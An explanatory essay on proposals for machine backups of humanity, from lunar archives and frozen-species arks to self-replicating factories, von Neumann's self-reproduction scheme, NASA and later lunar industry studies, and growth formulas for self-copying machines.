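# Self-replicating and autonomous machines as a backup for humanity: engineering and governance

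## What is a machine backup of humanity, and who has proposed one?

A machine backup of humanity is a system that would preserve, restore or continue human civilisation after a catastrophe, without people operating it. Nobody has built one. The idea combines two older practices. One is keeping spare copies of things that would be hard to replace, as the Svalbard Global Seed Vault in the Norwegian Arctic does for crops. The other is the study of self-replicating machines, which are machines or whole factories that can make working copies of themselves from the materials around them. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a history of that study, dates the first rigorous theory and the first working examples, in software and hardware, to the 1940s and 1950s.

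A seed vault is useful only if someone opens it. A vault run by self-replicating machinery could in principle replace its own worn parts, outlast its builders and put its contents to use. Proposals vary widely in how many of these abilities they include. They come from an astronautics journal, a paper on mathematical logic, a university robotics laboratory, magazine essays and replies on social media. Several appear in writing that is mainly about something else.

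### Collapse and extinction

A collapse, in which industrial society fails but some people survive, calls for different equipment than an extinction, in which nobody survives. The two tend to be conflated in this literature.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity's Data on the Moon*, expect a new technological civilisation on the order of 10,000 years from now if some humans survive, and they think the survivors could probably rebuild most of what they had lost. If humans die out but other life survives, they expect the next civilisation to come from a different animal lineage, on the order of 100 million years from now. They think a faster replacement is unlikely because it would need a catastrophe that killed every human but spared the great apes, and a germ dangerous enough to kill every human might well infect other species too.

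Survivors of a collapse could still do the work of rebuilding, but they would be short of knowledge. The Arch Mission Foundation's *Our Vision*, the founding statement of a non-profit that makes very durable libraries, claims that most collective knowledge would vanish within a decade of a global catastrophe and that rebuilding would take centuries. It proposes leaving good archives. Long (2018) addresses the same case in *The Apkallu Initiative*, with an artefact that would help a small remnant of humanity restart civilisation. Such survivors might find an automatic factory useful, but they could do without one, and it would use land and materials they wanted for other purposes.

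If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to read an archive or plant the seeds in a seed bank. Unless some other intelligent being found them, machines would have to do the work. Machines that can operate without people therefore matter mainly in the case of extinction.

The line between collapse and extinction is not perfectly sharp, because a remnant too small or too poor to recover might dwindle for generations and then die out. Unattended machines could matter a good deal to people in that position. Shapiro had earlier suggested a sanctuary on the Moon that would hold a full copy of humanity's digital and biological records and communicate with survivors by radio. Turchin and Denkenberger call this "a weak idea", because anyone who still had a radio receiver could also have kept the data, and because transmitters built with current technology would not last more than several hundred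 years. I think they dismiss it a little too quickly. Their second objection is solid, but the first is weaker because a working radio is a much smaller thing to save than a library.

### Four levels of ambition

It helps to sort the proposals by what they leave for somebody else to do.

| Level | What the system does | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Passive archive | Holds information, perhaps with some DNA, and does nothing | Someone to find it, read it and act on it |
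| Automated biological store | Keeps seeds, eggs, sperm or tissue frozen, running its own power, cooling and handling | Someone to take the material out and re-establish it |
| Restoration of people | Grows human beings from stored material and raises them | A habitable site, and equipment that still works after the wait |
| Continuation | Runs and extends industry and research by itself, with or without people | Energy and raw materials |

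Only restoration and continuation fully meet the definition of a machine backup. However, nearly all the proposals that give engineering details, such as dimensions, data rates and storage temperatures, are for archives and biological stores. Proposals that rely less on people have been worked out in less detail.

### Archives on the Moon

Turchin and Denkenberger's store is for the case in which every human is dead and no machine is running. Turchin calls it "plan C" in the online forum post that introduced their paper, *Surviving global risks through the preservation of humanity's data on the Moon*. Plan A is to prevent a global catastrophe, and plan B is to survive one in a refuge, such as a nuclear submarine.

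The main message would lie under the lunar surface near a pole, because the Moon changes far more slowly than the Earth. A large geometric figure of small craters or trenches would mark the place. The store would hold human DNA and long recordings of human life and child-rearing, since Turchin and Denkenberger doubt that recreating a human being without a human culture to grow up in would be ethical. Ideally, it would also keep receiving news until humanity died out, so whoever found it could learn what had gone wrong.

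The finders would bring humans back as their part of what the two authors call an "acausal" deal, a trade between parties who can never negotiate. Humans supply scientific data and a detailed warning about how a civilisation dies, and the finders recreate humans in return. The authors admit that the finders could take the data and do nothing.

The storage media are the best-supported part of the plan. The Rosetta disk, a nickel disk with tens of thousands of pages of microscopic text, is expected to last 10,000 years on Earth. The Memory of Mankind project aims to preserve ceramic plates in a salt mine for a million years. Media meant to last longer are experimental. The makers of a laser-written quartz glass claimed that a coin-sized piece could hold 360 terabytes and last 13 billion years at 190 °C, but they had recorded only a small piece of text when Turchin and Denkenberger wrote. Heat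 tests of another design, tungsten lines sealed in silicon nitride, suggest that it could last a million years at room temperature, and possibly far longer.

The rest of the plan depends on a new intelligent species evolving within the roughly 600 million years that complex life may have left on Earth. That species would have to notice the figure, reach the Moon, decode the message, master human reproduction and then decide to go ahead. Turchin and Denkenberger also set aside two statistical arguments that would make a second civilisation on the same planet look less likely, because these lower the chance of success without reducing it to zero. This is a reasonable defence of a cheap project, though not of an expensive one, and they propose to keep costs low by adding data carriers to landers that others already plan to send.

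Parts of such a programme exist. The Arch Mission Foundation put a disk carrying Asimov's *Foundation* novels into orbit around the Sun on the first Falcon Heavy rocket in 2018. Lunar Mission One planned to drill 20 to 100 metres into a polar crater and leave data, DNA and hair in the hole, but in 2018 it was struggling to raise money.

*A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) instead assumes that people will be living on the Moon when disaster strikes the Earth. The record is meant for settlers at a base such as the one NASA was planning for the end of this decade. This removes the two hardest problems in plan C, because the record no longer has to last for millions of years or be understandable to strangers. It would be loaded with data before going to the Moon and then receive updates from Earth by laser, much as an aircraft's black box keeps recording until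 a crash.

They size the store with a simple sum:

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\left[a_i e^{r_i d}+(1-a_i)(1+r_i d)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the capacity needed, in bytes. For each category of data $i$, such as books or films, $q_i$ is the initial amount and $r_i$ is the yearly growth rate. The switch $a_i$ is 1 if the category grows exponentially and 0 if it grows linearly. The calculation assumes maintenance, because $d$ is the number of years until somebody replaces or repairs the system.

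Ezell and colleagues assume the laser link would run at 622 megabits per second, the rate of NASA's Lunar Laser Communications Demonstration. Running continuously, it would carry about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ bytes a year, or roughly one byte for every 26 million of the approximately 6.4 × 10²² bytes the world created or copied in 2020. They therefore propose to send books, research, films, images of the Earth and the genomes of known species, and little else. They judge the rate sufficient for the literature, though satellite images would need a faster link.

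The scheme had no external funding. Its proposers openly acknowledge that its main weakness is that recovery would depend on whether the lunar settlement could sustain itself once supplies from Earth stopped. If it could not, the settlement would still die out, only later, even with an excellent library.

In an interview reported by Infobae, a Spanish-language news site, SpaceX head Elon Musk proposed a simpler backup that would store archives on the Moon and Mars. They would be engraved by laser on stone or another tough material so that people could read them without electricity or a computer. The archives are meant for survivors of a collapse, and Musk's example was the fall of Rome, after which Europeans lost engineering skills for centuries. Infobae found no launch date, budget or official SpaceX mission for the idea, and Musk did not specify what the archives should contain.

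### Stores of living material

Regrowing a forest would take biological material as well as data. *Lunar Ark* (2021), from SpaceTREx, a robotics laboratory at the University of Arizona, sets out the most detailed plan for keeping such material off the Earth. The ark would hold seeds, spores, sperm, eggs and DNA from 6.7 million species of plants, animals and fungi. Smithsonian Magazine's *Sending DNA From Earth's 6.7 Million Species to the Moon* likens it to a backup hard drive for a dead planet. The article quotes Jekan Thanga, one of the ark's chief architects, on why he wants it elsewhere: "Earth is naturally a volatile environment."

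The site would be a lava tube, a tunnel left by flowing lava, about 80 to 100 metres below the lunar surface. The rock overhead would shield it from radiation, small meteorites and the Moon's large temperature swings. SpaceTREx expects the tube to be about −25 °C, but the samples need −180 to −196 °C, so solar panels on the surface would have to power refrigeration throughout the lunar day and night. Lifts would run down vertical shafts to cylindrical rooms 25 metres long and 10 metres across, where mobile robots with jointed arms would fetch and return cassettes of frozen samples from rotating shelves. The designers compare it to a library from which a future user could check out a species.

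Robots would run the Lunar Ark's fully automated store. Restoring a destroyed ecosystem might take hundreds of years, and although robots could do some of that work, SpaceTREx expects to need "a small crew of human custodians" throughout. The Ark would therefore be very useful to surviving humans who could travel in space, but useless after human extinction unless someone added machines that could replace the custodians.

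SpaceTREx estimates that the lava tubes may have stayed pristine for three to four billion years, but that frozen grains, eggs, sperm and DNA will keep for many decades, perhaps centuries, so the samples limit how long the archive could last. In 2021 the team was still studying feasibility, and robots had yet to explore a lava tube and confirm that conditions inside are as hoped. The team planned to begin between 2026 and 2029, with seeds and spores of common plants and food crops.

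Other proposals make the cargo small enough to leave the Earth's neighbourhood. Scientific American's *Noah's Spaceship* describes a hypothetical CubeSat, a satellite about the size of a shoebox or smaller, carrying the genomes of the Earth's species. Philip Lubin, who designs laser-driven interstellar probes, has written of a "genetic ark" aboard tiny wafer-like craft. According to Centauri Dreams' *Planetary Protection in an Interstellar Mode* (2021), he modelled it on the Svalbard vault. Distance protects such a cargo from almost anything that could happen on Earth, but it also makes the cargo much less likely ever to be used.

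### Machines that would restore people

A backup that doesn't rely on custodians or on aliens finding it has to produce people itself. The usual suggestion is to store frozen embryos and grow them through ectogenesis, the development of an embryo or fetus outside a human body.

Next Nature's 2021 essay *Humans could recolonize earth after mass extinctions with ectogenesis* proposes storing embryos and plant seeds in deep underground bunkers for short catastrophes and in fully automated orbiting spacecraft for long ones. Once the surface was habitable again, the system would thaw the embryos and raise them.

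A similar proposal appeared three years earlier in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018), a paper on formal systems in mathematical logic that can, in a limited sense, prove their own consistency. The paper also suggests how computers built on such systems might be used. If global warming left the Earth uninhabitable for perhaps a thousand years, a fleet of computers and robots would spend several thousand years making the climate hospitable again, then repopulate the planet from frozen embryos of humans and other mammals. The machines would have "temporary control" of civilisation's destiny in the meantime.

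The proposal has little engineering detail, and doesn't explain how a robot fleet would stay in repair for several thousand years or how it would cool a planet. But it clearly states the complete idea, in which everyone has died and machines work alone to bring people back. It also addresses a problem that the embryo schemes tend to pass over. Keeping embryos frozen may be the easy part, because whatever killed everyone may also have wrecked the place where the children are supposed to live. The machines would then have to build up an industry before they could raise any children.

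### Von Neumann's Ark

The most ambitious proposal is "von Neumann's Ark", which Reser (2022) describes in *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory* as a "seed AI" that would remain after human extinction and could revive people from leftover DNA. In AI writing, a seed AI is a starting program that can improve itself, so its builders need not supply every ability it will eventually have. The work has grown since its first version and now cites research from 2024, so the Ark may have been added after 2022.

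The two halves of this design depend on each other. The embryo schemes require people to freeze embryos and perfect artificial wombs while there is still time. Using leftover DNA requires almost no preparation, but the machines must then do the missing science alone, because no laboratory today can produce a living child from a dead person's DNA. A fixed program could not do that research, however well it maintained itself. The Ark therefore belongs at the level of continuation, with the restoration of people as one task among several, and the research has to succeed before the restoration can start.

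Computers eventually wear out, and so do the robots that repair them, so an AI running a research programme of unknown length would have to manufacture replacements for both. Von Neumann's name on the Ark points to this requirement, since he worked out the theory of machines that copy themselves.

In describing the mind that would run the backup, Reser focuses mainly on working memory, the small set of things a person holds in mind at once. He objects that present AI systems stop learning when their training ends and generally sit idle between tasks. In his alternative, the system keeps a fixed number of active items, $K$. At every step it retains a fraction $r$ of them and replaces the other $(1-r)K$ with the items in its memory that best fit the whole current set. For example, a state holding A, B, C and D might be followed by one holding B, C, D and E. Because each state overlaps with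 the one before, the system can pursue a line of thought without anyone prompting it. The higher $r$ is, the more slowly the subject changes.

Reser presents this as a design for AI in general, but it is also attractive for a caretaker that will never receive another instruction. He also proposes ways to test it, such as interrupting the system with distractions and measuring how well it resumes its earlier line of thought. A good result would be encouraging, but it would be weak evidence that a machine could keep to a purpose for centuries.

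Elsewhere in the same collection, Reser worries that companies might accidentally create conscious machines in enormous numbers. He therefore wants AI tools to work in short episodes with a definite end, keep their memories in outside documents, and have no lasting sense of self or open-ended goals. This advice is hard to apply to an Ark, whose goal is extremely open-ended. An Ark might follow it by working through a long series of bounded jobs, each starting from the written records of the last, which would give it what Reser describes as continuity of work without continuity of experience. Alternatively, its builders could accept the risk of making a conscious caretaker. Reser allows exceptions of that sort if they are deliberate and go through ethical review.

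### How much of the Ark is new?

Most elements of Reser's proposal predate it. The hope that machines might preserve something human after our extinction is about a century old. *The Next Evolution*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, identifies this hope in the work of Karel Čapek, in John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" and in the work of Williams, at a time when other writers treated the same prospect as a threat. These imaginative works contained no designs.

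The idea of a self-copying spacecraft, or von Neumann probe, came later. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey of the field, reports no evidence that von Neumann ever described a self-replicating machine for interstellar exploration, and credits the idea to Arbib. It also notes that "von Neumann machine" already meant an ordinary stored-program computer. *More Recent Developments*, from the same history as the chapter on Čapek and Campbell, records that Frank Tipler was writing about "von Neumann probes" by 1980.

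Tipler argued that such a probe could never become obsolete, because its owners could radio it instructions for the latest devices after it reached another star. He was thinking of a living civilisation that wanted to explore the galaxy cheaply. A backup would have to work after that civilisation was gone, so it would be limited to the knowledge it carried at launch unless it could invent things for itself. The seed AI would provide that ability, which is the strongest reason to regard the Ark as more than another such probe.

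The idea that a probe might outlive its makers had appeared in print by 2018. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018), a paper on why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations, remarks that a probe's offspring "might survive much longer than the species itself". It adds, however, that lineages of machines may face the same limits on long-run survival as lineages of animals, in which case spreading widely through space could be nearly as hard for probes as for a biological species. The paper is not about backups, but its warning that machine lineages may also die out applies to them.

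Turchin and Denkenberger, also in 2018, had already proposed that another species and its AI systems could recreate humans from stored DNA. The logic paper of the same year describes robots and computers repopulating the Earth without any help. Edge's *The Last Question*, a collection of questions from scientists and other thinkers, includes the more general question of how to maintain backup options for quickly rebuilding an advanced civilisation after human extinction.

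Others had already proposed the goal, the self-copying machines and the revival of people from DNA. Reser's contribution is to combine them, and in particular to let a self-improving AI work out whatever its builders had not. This saves the builders a great deal of work, but it means that nobody has yet designed the hardest parts.

### Optimus as a "von Neumann machine"

Musk brought the idea to a much larger audience in 2026. The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft 'Von Neumann probe'* (2026) reports that in February he claimed Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, would become the first von Neumann machine. In June Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, publicly asked whether SpaceX should build a self-replicating spacecraft. Musk replied that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the first von Neumann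 probe.

The headline calls this a SpaceX vision, which overstates a one-sentence reply from Musk. The report gives no design, budget or date. Armstrong was interested in exploring the galaxy quickly without sending humans, and the exchange was not about a backup. Armstrong, not Musk, added that such a craft would extend "the light of consciousness, just not human consciousness", which falls well short of restoring people.

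Musk's formula also omits most of what a self-replicating machine needs. The same report lists three requirements for a self-replicating probe: the means to extract raw materials from its surroundings, a factory to turn them into finished parts and assemble them, and enough intelligence to deal with trouble. Robots might supply the labour and some of the intelligence, and the panels would supply power, but the formula does not include the mines, the furnaces or the factory that makes the next robot's motors and chips.

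## How would a factory that copies itself work?

A self-replicating machine needs labour, power, materials and instructions. In the late 1940s, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to handle the instructions. Engineers have since worked on the other three, mostly in plans for industry on the Moon or in deep space. They wanted cheap manufacturing or exploration and expected people on Earth to help, so their figures need some adjustment before they apply to a factory with nobody left alive to repair it.

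### Von Neumann's scheme

NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the record of a 1980 summer study, lists several of the usual objections to self-replicating machines. One is that self-copying seems logically impossible because it leads to an infinite regress. To build a copy of itself, a machine needs a description of itself. That description is part of the machine, so it must include a description of the description, and so on without end. Another objection is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. For example, an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars could make an assembly line.

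Von Neumann avoided the regress with an architecture that *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls "deceptively simple". It has four parts:

1. The constructor, $A$, reads the description of a machine and builds that machine.
2. The copier, $B$, duplicates a description without acting on it.
3. The controller, $C$, runs the constructor and then the copier, puts the new description into the new machine and switches it on.
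4. The description, $\phi(X)$, is a tape of coded instructions for building a machine $X$.

Suppose the tape describes the first three parts together, so that it is $\phi(A+B+C)$. The constructor reads it and builds a second constructor, copier and controller. This new machine is complete but has no tape, so it cannot build anything. The copier then duplicates the tape, and the controller inserts the duplicate:

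$$(A+B+C)+\phi(A+B+C)\;\to\;2\,\big[(A+B+C)+\phi(A+B+C)\big]$$

The tape describes the constructor, copier and controller but not itself, which avoids an infinite regress of descriptions within descriptions. The machine follows the tape as instructions for building those parts, and it also copies the tape without interpreting it.

Hein and Baxter (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel*, write $I_b + M_a \to M_b$ for a machine $M_a$ that follows the instructions $I_b$ to build a machine $M_b$. If the instructions describe $M_a$ itself, the result is another $M_a$. Without a copier to duplicate the instructions, they would stay with the parent, and the new machine could not build another.

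It is easy to confuse a description with a builder. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner on a mistake that the physicist Erwin Schrödinger made in 1944. Schrödinger thought that chromosomes were both the plan and the builder, when they contain only the plan. Similarly, an archive with perfect blueprints for a factory can't build one, because it holds $\phi$ but has no $A$, $B$ or $C$.

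Von Neumann partly accepted the objection that machines can only make things simpler than themselves. He thought it was true of machines with fewer than some minimum number of parts, which he guessed to be in the millions if the parts were simple. Above that number, he thought, a machine could build its equal or something more complex.

His constructor was also universal, meaning it could build any machine made from a given set of parts. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes the objection that replication needs much less than this, because a factory only has to build itself. A backup would fall in between, because it would have to make its own parts and also any equipment needed to restore people or continue research.

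A machine could also copy itself without a stored description. Laing showed in 1976 that it could instead build an analyser that moves over the parent machine, identifies each component and reports back. NASA judged that a stored program should still be the main method for real machines, because the alternatives are more complicated. A stored program is also preferable for a backup, because a machine that copies its own body will copy any damage too, and after enough generations nobody may remember what the original looked like.

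### What the scheme leaves out

Von Neumann first imagined his machine surrounded by a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up a part, tests whether it is the one the tape calls for, throws it back if not, and tries again. He put off the question of fuel, and he admitted that taking the parts for granted left out half the problem, perhaps the more important half.

How much a machine achieves by copying itself depends on the parts it starts with. NASA gives the example of a row of robots that are complete except for one fuse each. A working robot could "reproduce" by inserting a fuse into its neighbour, but whoever built the neighbour would already have done nearly all of the work. At the other extreme, a machine might build a copy of itself from a cloud of unsorted atoms. A useful factory would fall somewhere between these extremes, and one meant as a backup would have to be much closer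 to the second, because no suppliers would be left to make its parts.

NASA suggests measuring the difficulty by the length of the shortest program that could do the job. It estimates about 10⁶ bits for von Neumann's later, purely mathematical machine, which ran on a grid of cells. A lunar factory that started from raw soil would need up to about 10¹² bits, compared with about 10¹⁰ in the human genome. A memory of 10¹² bits (125 gigabytes) was state of the art in 1980, but an ordinary phone can now hold that much. Writing a correct program is still hard, and there would be no chance to send a correction later.

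### Four kinds of closure

Closure is the share of a self-replicating system's needs that the system can supply itself. *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a paper that starts from equipment for extracting water and oxygen on the Moon, argues that a self-replicating machine needs nearly 100% closure of matter, energy and information. Full closure of matter means that the factory can make all its components and all the tools it uses to make them. Splitting matter into materials and parts is useful because a factory could have all the right metals and still be unable to shape them.

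Materials closure requires a site with every necessary chemical element, and machinery that can extract each one fast enough. In 1995, Lackner and Wendt proposed auxons, robots 10 to 30 cm in size that would dig up desert soil, refine it in electric ovens and build more robots and solar panels. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, they showed that the ten most common elements in the soil could supply all the chemicals used in refining it. But they didn't list the elements in the robots themselves, or in the furnaces, sensors and chip-making plant, so they never established closure for the whole colony. Their refining process would also run at up to 2,300 °C, and they acknowledged that hydrogen was very likely to leak from it.

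Parts closure takes more work to prove. Someone would have to list every part in the factory, down to the screws, washers and springs, and show that the factory's own workshops could make enough of each within one copying cycle. Workshops that can make every type of part may still be too slow. If they make bearings at half the required rate, each copy takes twice as long, however quickly they make the other parts.

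Energy closure requires the factory to capture enough power to run itself and to build the power supply for its copy. Information closure requires all the designs, control programs and methods of diagnosing faults to be on site. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes several ways the 1980 team considered getting round this second requirement. Workers on Earth could control the machines directly, people could supervise while the computer did the routine work, or a crew could live in the factory. Any of these would be reasonable for a lunar industry, but none would be possible for a backup after human extinction.

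NASA's method for reaching closure was to look for gaps, add machines to fill them, and then check the enlarged factory for new gaps. The check has to be repeated because the factory must also be able to make each new machine's parts. Each new machine also adds to the mass that the factory must copy in every future cycle. Closing the last gap may require a heavy machine that makes only a few grams of components, so most designs use a stock of those components instead.

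### One cycle of the NASA lunar factory

NASA's team imagined landing a 100-tonne seed factory on the Moon, where it would use only local resources. They chose this mass, about that of four Apollo lunar landers, partly because it seemed a credible load for the rockets NASA expected to have. They did not calculate it from a complete parts list.

In this design, a cycle begins with 12 tonnes of paving robots preparing the site. Mining robots weighing 4.4 tonnes in total dig up soil, and processing plants separate it into usable materials. Workshops turn these into parts, which go to a warehouse until a full set is ready. Another 4 tonnes of mobile robots handle assembly and repairs, and a central computer coordinates the work.

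The designers allowed one year for the cycle. To make another 100 tonnes in that time, the factory would have to produce more than 11 kg of finished parts every hour without a break. If a lack of sunlight limited it to working 40% of the time, it would need to make about 29 kg an hour.

When assembly is complete, the parent copies its program into the new factory. It should then test the new factory before letting it build anything, because a fault in the copy could pass to all of its descendants. According to NASA, the parent would need to be able to inspect the new factory, compare it with the stored design and note the differences. It would also need to be able to start the new factory, watch how it behaves, and repair or reject it if something is wrong. The NASA team drew these abilities from theoretical work on automata, and no one had shown that a robot could inspect a chemical plant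 this way.

The team also had to decide what a copy should inherit. A parent factory could pass on its original program or a version it had improved while running. Passing on the improved version would let later factories adapt to local conditions, but errors could be passed on as easily as improvements. In the NASA plan, people would have told the two apart, since the factory was to be reprogrammable from Earth and each new model could follow a revised design. A backup working without people would need a way to tell them apart on its own, or it would have to copy its program unchanged.

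### Starting with crude machines

A seed factory doesn't have to be able to copy itself when it lands. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, proposed delivering a much smaller set of machines and letting it grow into a complete industry over six main generations, about two years apart.

The first set of machines weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a solar-cell maker, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. These are advanced machines from Earth, but they can produce only poor alloys and simple parts. The second generation therefore weighs 2.5 times as much as the first for the same work. The third weighs 1.5 times as much, and from the fourth onwards there is no extra weight. Metzger and colleagues compare this to starting with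 the machines of the 1700s and advancing to those of the 2000s in a few decades. Progress should be faster than it was historically because people on Earth already know the designs.

Their model assumes that the eight printers together make 4 kg of parts an hour and run 70% of the time. That comes to about 49 tonnes in two years, enough for about two and a half sets of the heavier second-generation machines. But commercial printers at the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kg an hour each, while the model assumes 0.5 kg. At the lower speed, a generation might last as long as ten years. They suggest printing moulds and casting most of the parts, which they expect would reach 1 kg an hour.

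The factory first imports whole machines from Earth, then only boxes of electronics, and finally only chips. The target is to make 90% of the electronics on the Moon in the third generation, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth. Metzger and colleagues insist on making the last few per cent there too, because if each new machine needs even a few grams of chips from Earth, doubling the number of machines doubles the shipments. Within a few decades, even the chips would be too expensive to launch.

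The study modelled two main cases. With the printers working at full speed, a total of 41 tonnes from Earth grows into an industry of up to 40,000 tonnes with as many as 100,000 robots. At half speed, 12 tonnes from Earth grows into 156 tonnes with 60 robots. In the half-speed case, the mass levels off near 100 tonnes before full closure, which the study treats as agreement with NASA's 1980 figure. This is fairly weak confirmation, because NASA chose that figure partly to suit its rockets.

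The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. Cutting the working time from 70% to 40% makes the final industry more than ten times smaller. If the robots take three times as long to assemble things, the mass launched from Earth rises to about 83 tonnes, unless the planners accept a delay of six to eight years. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the machines and of employing people to operate them remotely.

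For a backup, the gradual approach is attractive because a launch of 12 tonnes is much easier to arrange than one of 100. But after the landing, people on Earth would have to steer the early robots, work out why things had failed and send electronics until at least the fifth generation. If everyone on Earth died in year six, the industry would stop developing, with only its crude machines and whatever spare electronics it had. The programme would therefore have to finish before the catastrophe.

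Metzger and colleagues also avoid the word "self-replicator" for their system, which would resemble an economy. Specialised sites would trade with one another, and a single laboratory might make chips for the entire Moon. This is efficient, but a backup would need at least a second laboratory, since losing the only one would eventually stop everything else.

### A probe that carries its own electronics

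Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, accepted incomplete closure and asked how much copying would be worthwhile with existing or nearly available technology. They designed a spacecraft of less than 100 kg that would mine asteroids, print metal parts and assemble them with a robotic arm.

The probe would make 47 kg of each copy and take the other 23 kg from its stores, so it would replicate roughly 70% of its mass. It could make the frames, brackets, antennas and other mechanical parts. The computers, sensors, solar cells, wiring and optics would come from Earth. The choice of printer shows why a design with lower closure can be better. A laser printer that fuses metal powder would weigh over 100 kg and draw about 1 kilowatt, while one that prints with metal clay weighs about 5 kg and draws 50 watts. The clay printer is less capable, but the probe can copy most of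 it.

Borgue and Hein calculate that launching such a probe becomes cheaper than launching ordinary ones after about 17 copies. An ordinary probe would weigh about 25 kg, and the stocked parts for each copy weigh 23 kg, so each copy saves only about 2 kg of launch mass. Taken at face value, these rounded masses would put the break-even point above 20 copies rather than at 17. The calculated break-even point falls to 7 copies if the probe can make 75% of its own mass, and to 4 at 90%.

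The asteroid survey paper gives no time for a copying cycle and states that it sacrifices detail about the replication process to concentrate on the technologies. People on Earth would still handle some of the navigation. Copying would end when the stored supplies run out, which is acceptable for a survey of a few dozen asteroids but would give a backup a fixed lifetime.

| Plan | Starting mass | Time for a copy or generation | What comes from outside |
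|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 100 tonnes | 1 year | A small remainder, just short of full closure |
| Auxons | Not given; robots of 10 to 30 cm | 3 to 6 months | Not established |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes at first, 12 or 41 in total | 2 years | Electronics and robots at first, nothing by the sixth generation |
| Borgue and Hein | Under 100 kg, plus stocked parts | Not given | About 30% of each copy |

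These figures all come from design studies. The auxons have the shortest cycle time, and their designers did the least to show where the parts would come from.

### How fast the machines would multiply

Growth depends on how quickly factories make copies and how quickly they wear out. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* borrows the standard formula from population biology, in which the growth rate is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a factory takes an average of $B$ years to build a copy and lasts an average of $L$ years, the number of factories $N$ changes as follows:

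$$N(t)=N_0\,e^{(1/B-1/L)t},\qquad T_{\text{double}}=\frac{\ln 2}{1/B-1/L}$$

If a factory takes two years to build a copy and lasts five years, the net growth rate is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 a year, and the number of factories doubles about every 2.3 years. If factories last only two years, new ones only replace those that wear out, and the number doesn't grow. Rejected copies also slow growth. If one copy in five fails its tests, the doubling time in the first example rises from 2.3 years to about 3.5.

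The formula somewhat overstates growth because it assumes that copies arrive in a steady stream from the first day. If each factory instead delivers one finished copy at the end of each build period, the population grows more slowly, at a rate of $\ln 2/B-1/L$. With the same two-year build and five-year life, it doubles in about 4.7 years. With a two-year life, it would shrink by about a quarter in each build period. Durability therefore matters at least as much as speed for a backup, since a slow factory that lasts for decades will outgrow a fast one that wears out quickly.

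Growth also depends on how many copies each factory makes and whether it keeps making them. *Self-replicating systems*, a 1980 NASA memorandum by Vontiesenhausen and Darbro, compares several patterns of growth and outlines a 20-year development programme. If every factory makes $D$ copies in each cycle and never stops, there are $(1+D)^n$ factories after $n$ cycles. If each makes one batch of $D$ copies and then turns to other work, there are $(D^{n+1}-1)/(D-1)$. With two copies per batch, two cycles give nine factories in the first case and seven in the second.

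A self-copying factory that places its copies against its own sides soon runs out of room. On a flat surface, the number of factories doubles for only three to five generations, depending on the shape of the units, and after that only the factories at the edge can expand. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives one layout for square units with $2n^2-6n+8$ factories after $n$ cycles. After ten cycles that is 148, compared with 1,024 if doubling were unobstructed. Starting at several sites far apart postpones the slowdown. A backup intended to have only enough industry to maintain itself might never grow large enough to be affected, though whether copying would stop at that size is a separate question.

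### Estimates for robots on Earth

A backup on Earth might be able to start with the industry that people left behind. Two rough calculations indicate how quickly such an industry could double if AI did all the planning and control cheaply and as well as the best human workers, but physical technology stayed as it is now.

One estimate of how fast factories could copy themselves starts from existing US factories. In 2022, US manufacturers added value equal to a little under half the worth of their plant and equipment. If all of that value had gone into new plant and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Better management by AI might make the factories two to four times as productive. With some allowance for the optimistic assumptions in this calculation, the estimated doubling time is about one year or less.

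The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of its own construction at the wage of a productive manual worker. A simple calculation gives about five months. More realistic assumptions raise this to one to two years, but removing the cost of human planning and supervision, if that is half the total, lowers it to about one year. In practice, the first doublings might take a few years.

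Later factories could copy themselves faster. Learning rates in other industries suggest that the stock of robots might double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which gives a very loose limit on how fast the stock could grow in the distant future.

These estimates assume a working industrial economy, with its mines, ports, power stations and chip plants, and they measure growth in money. That measure treats a dollar's worth of castings as equal to a dollar's worth of chips, which only makes sense if chips are for sale. The estimates might apply after a pandemic that killed everyone and left the factories standing, provided that machines could already run them. The lunar studies are a better guide to recovery from a catastrophe that wrecked the factories too.

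### The limit set by stocked parts

A factory that cannot make everything will stop when its store runs out, however fast it grows. Let $S$ be the mass of stocked parts and $m$ the fraction of each new machine that must come from them. The total mass of machinery it can ever build is then

$$M_{\max}=\frac{S}{m}$$

Ten tonnes of stocked parts are enough for 1,000 tonnes of machinery if they make up 1% of its mass. That total includes replacements for machines that wear out, so less than 1,000 tonnes will be in service at any time.

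Suppose a 100-tonne factory has this store and grows at the rate in the first example, with a two-year build time and a five-year life. It would use up the store in about six and a half years, when roughly 700 tonnes of machinery would be running. Without further replacements, only about 13 tonnes would still work 20 years later. If the factory never grew and only replaced what wore out, it would need 20 tonnes of new machinery a year and the store would last 50 years, which is still a short time for a system that may have to repair a planet.

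The average also conceals a tighter limit. Each type of stocked part has its own ceiling, and the lowest one applies to the whole factory:

$$M_{\max}=\min_i\frac{S_i}{m_i}$$

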